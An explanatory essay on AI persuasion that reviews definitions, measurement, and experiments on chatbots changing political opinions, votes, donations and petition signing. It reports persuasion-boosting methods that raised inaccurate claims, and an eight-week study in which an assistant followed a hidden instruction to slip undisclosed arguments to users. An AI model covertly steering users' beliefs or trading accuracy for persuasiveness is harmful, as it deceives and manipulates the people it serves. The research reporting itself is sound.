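# AI and the contest over what people believe: persuasion, influence and developers' visions of the future

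## What would a contest for human minds be?

AI persuasion is a change in what people believe, prefer or do that is caused by communicating with an AI system or by messages it writes. Most of the discussion concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Advertisers, preachers, political parties and propaganda ministries have long tried to persuade people, but a language model can cheaply hold separate conversations with millions of people at once, and one company sets how it behaves in all of them. Control over these systems might therefore bring influence over what a whole population thinks, and companies, campaigns and governments might compete for it.

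They could be competing for any of three things, which are easy to run together:

- Whose arguments AI delivers. In the 2026 US midterm elections a few campaigns had chatbots canvass voters by text message, as Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, recounts.
- What AI assistants say by default. (An assistant is a general-purpose chatbot that people consult on their own initiative, and a default answer is what it says when nobody has asked it to take a side.) A tenant asks ChatGPT whether rent control works, and whatever lean the reply has goes back to choices that OpenAI made, deliberately or not.
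- What people believe about AI's own future. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), a page of product announcements, tells customers that AI can help bring about "a new renaissance of creativity and discovery".

A single episode can involve more than one of these. Tadepalli describes hundreds of fake accounts used to argue that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. The posts sounded to Tadepalli like a chatbot's writing. If a model did write them, someone was using AI to spread an argument about AI.

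### Where a model's answers come from

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains to policymakers how developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, and learns patterns in how people use language. The resulting base model contains a lot of information but has no consistent way of responding to people. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, rewarding outputs that human raters prefer and penalising those they dislike. This stage shapes much of how an assistant responds, including how it handles political questions. The developer then builds a product around the model, with a chat window, web search and filters for harmful content.

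An operator (the developer itself, or a business that pays to use the model) can also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. Someone who wants to slant an assistant's answers can do it slowly, through the training data and post-training, or quickly, by adding a sentence to the system prompt. Users normally see neither the training nor the system prompt.

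### Persuasion, manipulation and belief

Authors define the basic terms differently. In a review of the research, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) order them from broad to narrow. Influence is any change one party causes in another's beliefs or behaviour, including by coercion. Persuasion is influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist. It can be rational persuasion, which openly uses reasons and evidence, or manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief.

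Some philosophers use the word "persuasion" only for rational persuasion. Jones and Bergen prefer the broad usage, partly because an AI system instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix fair and unfair methods, and partly because there may be no sharp line between them. For example, a chatbot that gives five true facts in favour of a tariff and leaves out five true facts against it has not lied, but the listener cannot inspect what is missing. The broad usage is more practical for this subject. In this usage, persuasion is changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication, whether the methods are fair or unfair. Manipulation is the part of persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can inspect.

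Persuasion between humans usually requires the persuader to intend the result. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) drops that requirement for machines and defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. One of its cases is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022, after long conversations with the company's language model LaMDA, that the model was sentient. Google had no wish to convince him of this, and one can describe what happened without deciding whether a language model has intentions.

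Persuasion can change a person's opinions, attitudes or behaviour. Burtell and Woodside take the distinction between the first two from the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues, who in 1953 defined opinions as the answers a person usually gives to specific questions, and attitudes as the person's inclination to approach or avoid something. Someone may tell a pollster that vaccines are safe (an opinion), feel uneasy about the needle (an attitude) and fail to turn up at the clinic (a behaviour). Burtell and Woodside think the most dangerous effects of persuasion usually come from changed attitudes, because attitudes are closer to what people do.

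In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes drew a related distinction between beliefs that strongly inform people's actions and beliefs they profess mainly to show which group they belong to. The second kind is probably easier to change, and changing it has less effect. Barnes thought these beliefs still mattered, because the more people profess something for show, the more likely it is that someone will take it seriously and act on it. Most experiments on AI persuasion record what people say on a questionnaire, so this distinction matters for interpreting nearly every result in the field.

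### How researchers report an effect

An invented experiment shows the usual method. A thousand people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and the average is 50. The researchers randomly assign half of them to a conversation in which an AI argues for the policy. The other half form the control group and chat with the same AI about gardening. Afterwards, everyone rates their agreement again. The first group averages 57 and the control group 52.

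The argument's effect is 5 points, the gap between the treatment group's final score of 57 and the control group's 52. The treatment group's 7-point rise from the starting score overstates the effect, because the control group also rose by 2 points without hearing an argument. People reconsider a question when they see it twice, or guess what the researchers hope to hear. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so the final gap is a fair estimate of the argument's effect, apart from chance variation that shrinks as the sample grows.

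Other researchers use other scales, a seven-point one for example, and to compare results they often convert them into standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread of people's answers. If the answers in the invented experiment have an SD of 25 points, then

effect in SDs = (57 − 52) / 25 = 0.2.

A shift of 0.3 on a seven-point scale whose answers have an SD of 1.5 is also 0.2 SD, so the two experiments found effects of the same relative size. But the conversion makes the same 5-point shift look twice as large in a group whose answers are half as spread out.

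"Points" has a second meaning in this literature, which causes confusion. When the question is how someone will vote, one percentage point (pp) means that one person in a hundred changes their answer. A 5-point rise in agreement does not mean five more votes per hundred, because a voter can warm to a candidate by 5 points and still vote for the opponent. An average rise of 5 points also does not show who moved, since everyone may have shifted by 5 points, or one person in ten by 50.

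The comparison group matters as much as the unit. Tadepalli cites a June 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which AI models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. If the humans were at all persuasive, the AI models' effect would be larger when measured against a control group that heard no argument.

A questionnaire given straight after the conversation cannot show whether the change in opinion lasts. To estimate the effect on a whole population, researchers also have to multiply the effect on participants by reach, the share of the population that receives the message. If a chatbot moves its users by 5 points but only 2% of voters use it, average opinion across the electorate moves by 0.1 points.

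### Early statements of the worry

Barnes, a safety researcher who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, wrote the essay in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. It begins sceptically, arguing that short messages from strangers hardly ever change people's politics, as evolution would lead us to expect, since ancestors who were easy to manipulate would have fared badly. Friends and spouses probably do have a large effect, but there has never been a way to give large numbers of people that kind of time and attention. An AI that people talk to every day could do so, without needing superhuman powers of persuasion.

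The essay describes three versions of the technology. In the strongest, a person who knows that the AI may be lying talks to it for as long as they like, and has about a 50% chance of trusting it above all other sources for the next few days. In the first of two milder versions, a companion bot gains, over some months, as much influence as a charismatic and opinionated partner, and its maker fully controls its opinions. In the second, an assistant bot is so reliably right about daily matters that its user turns to it for answers they cannot check and lets it filter their news. Barnes gave the strongest version a 15% chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and each milder version a 30% chance, but called these "very made-up numbers". Barnes also judged the whole threat to be perhaps a tenth as large as that of AI systems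 pursuing goals their makers never intended.

Burtell and Woodside focused more on who would gain. They expected persuasive power to move towards those with AI expertise, money and personal data. If the law kept commercial firms away from certain persuasive systems, the advantage might pass to states or criminals. They also imagined someone watching an election debate and then messaging an AI romantic partner, which asks what they thought of the debate and gently casts doubt on one of the candidates.

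The idea reached a much larger audience in late October 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on social media that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence. He added that this could have some very strange outcomes. Lee (2023) reported the post for Fox News in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. Under Altman's forecast, AI might be more persuasive than anyone while people could still outperform it at most other things.

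Two years later Altman described a different fear in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an episode of Conversations with Tyler. He said safety discussions mostly concern bad people who misuse AI or an AI that sets out to take over. He found a third possibility scarier, in which the whole world talks to one model, the model keeps learning from the world, and it "subtly convinces you of something" without anyone intending it. The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

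### How many people use the assistants

When Barnes wrote, an AI assistant that much of the public consulted was hypothetical. OpenAI now counts 1.2 billion weekly users. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced in October 2026 that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The other figures below come from *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* (The News in Data, 2026), which gives the companies' own counts alongside estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower.

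| Assistant | Company's own count | Sensor Tower's estimate of monthly users, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion weekly (September 2026) | 1.1 billion |
| Gemini | 1 billion monthly (October 2026) | 662 million |
| Meta AI | 1 billion monthly (May 2025) | no figure given |
| Grok | 117 million monthly (March 2026) | no figure given |
| Claude | none published | 245 million |

These numbers are rough. Google claimed 900 million users in the month for which Sensor Tower estimated 662 million. Meta AI and Gemini are built into products people already had, such as WhatsApp and Android phones, and a given number of users is easier to reach over a month than over a week. OpenAI's figure may include some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academic colleagues, who acknowledge in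 a footnote that this can happen when someone has several accounts or clears their browser's cookies.

Still, the order of magnitude is clear enough. If the true number of people were 1.2 billion, that would be about one in seven people alive. An assistant that changed the mind of one in a hundred of them on some question would change 12 million minds. But most of those users are asking about recipes, homework or code, and may never raise the question.

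### Four positions

People who have thought about this disagree over where the power to shape beliefs lies, if there is much of it. Their views fall roughly into four positions, and one person can hold more than one.

- AI persuasion is a new source of power. Whoever has the best models, along with the money and data to use them, can argue with millions of people individually, which no party or ministry could afford to do with human staff.
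- Attention and habit keep it weak. An AI may win over someone who has agreed to sit and listen, but outside the laboratory most people do not listen, and rival campaigns with the same tools may cancel each other out.
- The real power lies in default answers. People come to an assistant unprompted and tend to trust it, so a slight and perhaps accidental lean in its everyday replies could matter more than any campaign that has to fight for attention.
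- The decisive persuasion is about AI itself. What the public and governments come to believe about superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work), its benefits and its dangers will settle who may build it and under what rules.

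## How persuasive is AI in conversation, and why?

Whether AI persuasion gives anyone a new source of power depends first on how well a model argues with someone who is already listening. Huang and Wang pooled the existing experiments in 2023 and found AI systems no more persuasive, on average, than human communicators. But in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report the contest that Tadepalli cites. AI models beat champion debaters and professional canvassers, even though the humans had time to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

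Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, is the first author of three key studies: this contest, a set of experiments published in *Science* in December 2025, and a study of petition-signing. The best evidence on conversational persuasion therefore comes largely from one overlapping team, which mostly asks paid survey-takers about British politics. The results are fairly consistent across the studies, but any flaw in the shared methods would affect all of them.

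### One conversation, step by step

As is usual in these studies, each participant in the contest answered the same three questions about one of ten UK policies before and after a randomly assigned conversation. Software matched them with an AI model or a human who would argue for the policy, or with ChatGPT for a chat about something non-political. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or a machine. Conversations lasted two to ten turns, and the typical persuasive one took six turns and 14 minutes. When comparing the groups, the researchers adjusted for the policy and for each person's initial answers.

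On average, the AI models moved people about 13 points further than the neutral chat did. Randomly recruited survey-takers, paid £12 an hour to attempt the same task, moved people 4.7 points.

### AI against expert persuaders

A random survey-taker may be a poor advocate, so the researchers sought better ones. They ran a three-week elimination tournament among 1,154 people and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let them choose the policies they thought they could argue best. Finally, they hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm at £140 an hour. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations on the job.

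| Human persuaders | Preparation | Humans' effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random survey-takers | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | a week's notice of the policies | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | about 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Each lead is uncertain by about 1.5 points either way. The best individual among the survey-takers, tournament winners and debaters was a debater whose estimated effect was still 4 points below the AI's. (These estimates pull individual scores towards the group average, but there was no sign in the raw scores of anyone who could reliably beat the AI.) Among participants who began by opposing the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human,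 depending on the group the human came from.

Perhaps the debaters only needed a proper look at their opponent. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could chat with the AI, read the instructions it had received, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about half as many factual claims again. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Measured against the AI in the same round of the study, the gap was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it. (The table shows 4.6 for the uncoached debaters because it uses AI's average over several rounds.)

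The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before each one, its lead fell to 0.0 points, give or take 1.7. People stayed in conversation with the slowed AI for as many turns as with the fast one, so boredom does not explain the drop. Under these limits, the AI was about as persuasive as a champion debater who had spent eight hours studying it, so its lead had come from how much it could say in the time available.

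The set-up favoured the AI in some ways. The researchers disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out of the humans' messages, so nobody could paste in a prepared paragraph as a campaign worker might. Humans also could not type while waiting for a reply. And everyone was talking to a stranger, whereas messages from a friend or a doctor can be unusually effective.

The whole contest also took place in text. A voice model has to talk at roughly human speed, which should remove part of AI's advantage, but it can still shift opinions. For *The Sound of Persuasion* (PNAS, 2026), researchers at Brigham Young and Purdue universities had an AI telephone about 4,300 Americans. According to a Russian newspaper report, Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), the calls lasted two or three minutes, and OpenAI's GPT-4o asked for the person's view on defence spending or aid to the poor and then argued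 for the opposite. On average, people's answers moved towards the model's position. Male and female voices were equally persuasive overall, although female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. The experiment had no human callers, so it doesn't show whether AI would still be more persuasive than people by telephone.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

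In the contest, the researchers told every AI to argue with facts and evidence, because that instruction had worked best in the *Science* experiments. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, describes those experiments, in which 19 models argued for 707 positions on British political issues.

Reports of that study give different numbers of participants. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) gives nearly 77,000, while others give about 42,000. Both figures come from the paper, whose three experiments had 76,977 participants in total. Many people took part in more than one experiment, so the number of different people was 42,357.

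The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and its knowledge of the participant, which let them estimate how much each affected persuasion. Unmodified commercial models typically shifted people's views by around 10 points. The gains described below are in addition to a baseline of roughly 7 to 10 points.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 |
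| Using OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion, openly available models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| Training for persuasion, developers' own frontier models | 0.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

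The successful method of training for persuasion used a second model, which the researchers trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Training a model just to imitate the most successful past conversations barely made it more persuasive.

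Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The 2025 preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports that a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, went from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a highly persuasive model and avoid whatever safeguards the large developers put on theirs.

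Large developers have a different kind of advantage, because they can make an assistant considerably more persuasive through ordinary updates, possibly without noticing. After OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, for whatever purpose, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one. Hackenburg and colleagues would expect a hundredfold increase in computing power to add only 3.2 points.

Personal data made much less difference to persuasion than people had feared. In the first experiment, the model saw the participant's starting score and their written reasons for it. In later ones, it could also draw on facts such as age, education and party. Using this information never added more than 1 point. Burtell and Woodside had expected persuasive power to move towards whoever holds personal data. These results count against that, at least for the kinds of data the researchers tried.

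Instructions made more difference. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that political scientists regard well did worse than that basic instruction: deep canvassing, which means drawing out the other person's views at length before arguing, and moral reframing, which means presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values. Both may still work well for humans, because people might take a human's listening more seriously.

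### Claim density

The leading explanation for these results is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in a conversation. In the *Science* experiments, the instruction to use facts raised the newer GPT-4o's claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and for 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

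In the contest with experts, the unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Participants rated the slowed AI about 12 points out of 100 lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much, and they found it more human-like. So slowing the AI mostly took away information. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and it predicted differences among the humans as well as among the AIs. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

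It is less clear why making more claims should persuade people. Suppose a model gives someone 37 reasons to support a new railway line. Each reason may persuade her a little. Perhaps only the one about her own commute mattered, and a longer list was more likely to include it. Or she may have taken in little of the detail and assumed that a case with so many reasons must be sound. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters because she has learned something relevant in the first two cases, while in the third, padding would have persuaded her just as well.

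The restriction on the AI also meant that its messages were shorter, arrived more slowly and contained fewer claims, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the claims.

Claim density can explain much of AI's lead over humans without being the only thing that makes someone persuasive. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation to the debaters' total, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The slowed AI made 12 but only tied with them. If going from 12 claims to 37 is worth about 4 points, going from fewer than 5 to 12 should be worth more than 3. In an analysis that included the slowed AI, humans came out 1.4 points ahead of AI at an equal number of claims, though that could just about be chance. Human experts may get more out of each claim, or the long waits may make an AI less persuasive however many claims it makes.

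### The cost in accuracy

An AI fact-checker that agreed closely with professional human fact-checkers rated 81% of the AI models' claims in the *Science* experiments as accurate. But accuracy fell when the researchers tried to make the models more persuasive. Instructing the models to use facts lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

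David Rand, a senior author of the paper, thinks a model that has to keep producing claims eventually runs out of true ones. He describes it as "grasping at straws" in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. If he is right, the falsehoods are a by-product of making so many claims, and being false does not make them persuasive. To check, the researchers told one large model to make information up, and it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real facts. This is limited evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Comparing all the conditions gives better support. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, having more inaccurate ones did not make the conversations more persuasive.

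False claims seem to work about as well as true ones. Participants in the contest with experts were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were inaccurate (correlation 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Making a model persuasive does not always make it less accurate. Training a model on successful past conversations made its claims about 5 percentage points more accurate and left its persuasiveness unchanged. In the later contest, some AI models were more accurate than the humans and others were far less accurate. A developer can probably make a persuasive model mostly truthful, but the people talking to the model would not notice if the developer didn't try.

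### Voters and candidates

Many people have never thought hard about the policies in these experiments, and loosely held opinions are easier to shift. Opinions of presidential candidates ought to be harder to change. Lin and colleagues tested this in a *Nature* paper, published the same day as the *Science* one, using chatbots that argued for a candidate in three national elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), written for Cornell University, where Rand works, gives the main results.

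In an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles during their countries' 2025 elections, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The 3.9-point shift in the US is much smaller than the results on policies, but about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that newer models outperform campaign advertisements.

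The largest shift came in Massachusetts, where about 500 people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. This may be because conversation moves people most when they have heard little about the subject. By the autumn of 2024, most Americans had heard a great deal about Trump, but far fewer had heard the arguments about psychedelics. Scientific American reports that the people who knew least about politics were the easiest to persuade.

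Facts again seem to explain much of the persuasion, which fell sharply when Lin and colleagues stopped the chatbots from using them. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, add that the team analysed 27 rhetorical strategies and found that supplying factual information was among the strongest predictors of success. Emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were rarer and less effective, and chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed a candidate's policies than when they discussed personality. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to the facts. Gordon Pennycook, another senior author, pointed out that social media users on the right also share more inaccurate information than users on the left.

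Participants in these election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which makes it harder to apply the results to a real campaign. It is not clear whether the AI would be more or less persuasive there. The warning might have put participants on their guard, but it also meant that they had agreed to hear the argument out.

### How long the effect lasts

Persuasion is of little use to a campaign if it wears off before election day. In the *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai put the figure for the US election experiment at about a third.

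Those were the best estimates until September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in the contest with experts, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. About two-thirds of those who had discussed policies answered the questions again. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

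The remaining effect of 1.9 points is modest, but it suggests that at least some of the original 12.9 points reflected real persuasion. People who had merely clicked through the survey, or had given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, would have had little reason to still lean the same way ten months later. The follow-up is also evidence against the idea that AI persuades by overwhelming people with text too fast to think about. Psychologists generally expect opinions formed without much thought to fade sooner, but AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans'.

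Because the persuasive effect fades, a campaign would want to hold its conversations in the last weeks before a vote, or it would have to hold several with each person. Nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether each conversation only restores an effect that then fades again.

### From opinions to actions

Almost all the evidence so far comes from what people say on questionnaires. In the last part of the contest with experts, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. Each participant then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised an extra 7p per person and the AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an extra 21p. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger donations, and a smaller part from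 more people donating. But the bonus was small and participants had only just received it. When the researchers offered them a new £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversations with the AI and the canvassers had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 British participants talk for about seven minutes with an AI that encouraged them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, accepted updates from the organisation and pressed the button to sign. The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The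 researchers found these effects similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages in earlier trials.

Claim density does not explain how many people signed the petition. In the first experiment, telling the AI to use facts nearly tripled its effect on people's support for the petition but made no difference to how many signed. In the second, which compared eight strategies, the same instruction raised the share of people who signed by the least, 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the AI mix all the methods. Asking people to plan exactly when and how they would act, and asking for small commitments before larger ones, both produced more signatures than facts about the issue.

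Overall, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. I would not read too much into the lack of correlation alone, because it rests on 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other. All eight strategies also raised signing by broadly similar amounts, so a correlation would be hard to detect. The fact that facts performed poorly in both experiments is more convincing evidence.

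This is probably because persuading people and mobilising them are different tasks. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, and it gained signatures mostly among people who did. Someone who already agrees that child poverty is a scandal does not need more statistics about it, but may need encouragement to sign. A campaign could therefore benefit a good deal from AI without changing anyone's mind, and an experiment that measured only opinions would miss that benefit. Since every strategy worked reasonably well, Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the hard part is getting people to talk to the AI at all.

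## Does AI persuade people in ordinary life?

For a message to change someone's mind, the person has to receive it and then accept it. The political scientist John Zaller built an influential theory of public opinion around those two steps in 1992. An experiment that pays people to discuss a policy with a chatbot guarantees the first step, so it measures only the second. In ordinary life either step can fail. A voter may never raise the policy with an assistant, may delete a campaign's text message unread, or may skim two sentences about tax and move on.

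### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested both steps together in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a working AI assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, then emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled. For at least the first four weeks, everyone used the assistant while it had no political instructions on the main experiment's topic, and earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip. People who already used another assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences. Average trust in the study's assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

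In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

- For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing position on universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- Another 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant.
- The remaining 632 also kept the ordinary assistant, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one conversation, inside a survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their position on UBI.

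The hidden instruction told the model to make its case only in conversations that already touched on something like jobs, money or automation, and to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation. This is stealth persuasion, in which an assistant slips undisclosed arguments into conversations about other things. In overt persuasion, the AI openly argues for a position throughout.

The researchers picked UBI to give the stealth arguments a good chance of persuading people. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians in both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it fits into everyday conversations about work and money. An AI company might also want to promote it, since Sam Altman chairs a non-profit that studies it.

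Even so, after five weeks the assistant had mentioned UBI to only a third of the stealth group. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and conversation suggestions about money to the home page. They did this for all three groups to keep the comparison fair. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen at least one mention, but UBI came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

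| Effect, compared with the ordinary assistant or a neutral chat | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question UBI index | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 pp | 21 pp |
| Feeling that the AI was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Feeling that the AI was biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

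The stealth effect is barely statistically significant, with a plausible range from zero to 0.069 SD, and no effect appeared in any of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment. The 1-point change in support is even less certain, since the data are consistent with anything from a 1.6-point loss to a 3.7-point gain.

### Why the effect was so small

Many people in the stealth group never heard an argument, which must explain part of the result. To find out how much, Velez and colleagues counted the people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. This is a stricter test than a mere mention of UBI. The hidden instruction raised the share who passed it by 51 percentage points among those who answered the final survey. If the instruction affected only people who heard an argument, the average effect across the whole group equals the effect on those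 people multiplied by 0.51. Therefore

effect on people who heard an argument = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

One overt conversation moved people about five times as far as hearing a stealth argument did. The rarity of stealth arguments therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and the remaining factor of five comes from how little people moved when they did hear one. If hearing a stealth argument had been as effective as the overt conversation, the whole group would have moved by about 0.18 standard deviations.

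The two models that powered the assistant could persuade people. In a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people, they moved opinions on UBI by 0.56 SD (DeepSeek V3.2) and 0.82 SD (Claude Sonnet 5). A likelier explanation is that the stealth arguments were too short. The sentences naming UBI had a median total of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. In survey experiments, the number of claims strongly predicts persuasion, so a passing remark should persuade much less than a sustained argument.

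Timing also made the stealth arguments look weaker. The researchers measured the overt effect straight after the conversation, whereas someone in the stealth group might have heard an argument weeks before the survey. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey. Among them, the estimated effect of hearing an argument was 0.14 SD, two-fifths of the overt effect. This comparison is only suggestive, because people's own behaviour determined who was in that subgroup.

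If the overt conversation's 0.36 SD effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the *Science* experiments, it would fall to about 0.14 SD within a month, roughly twice the stealth effect on people who heard an argument. A second survey planned for four weeks later would have tested this, but the researchers cancelled it because the first stealth effect was so small.

They also found no sign that extra stealth conversations persuaded people more. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many chances the assistant would get to persuade them. The third of the stealth group with the most predicted chances averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but moved no further. However, the experiment could have missed an effect. If every conversation added the same amount, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 SD, which is too small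 for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

### What users noticed

Even this restrained version made users somewhat suspicious. Compared with users of the ordinary assistant, the stealth group was also less willing to recommend the product to a friend and to keep using it, each by 0.11 SD. Their trust in it and the number of messages they sent did not measurably change, but the researchers were paying everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week, which could have hidden any tendency to use it less.

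The stealth arguments persuaded people about a tenth as much as the overt conversation did and raised about a tenth as much suspicion. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company wanting a larger effect would have to bring up politics more often or argue harder, and that people would notice either change more easily.

Their pilot study suggests another way. In July, before the UBI experiment, they gave some users an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health whenever the subject came up. The others got an assistant that gave a balanced view. The researchers then paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. After nine weeks the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. So a concealed bias can have a moderate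 effect when the conversation is already about the subject. The payment again guaranteed that people received the message, so the pilot doesn't show how often they would start such a conversation themselves.

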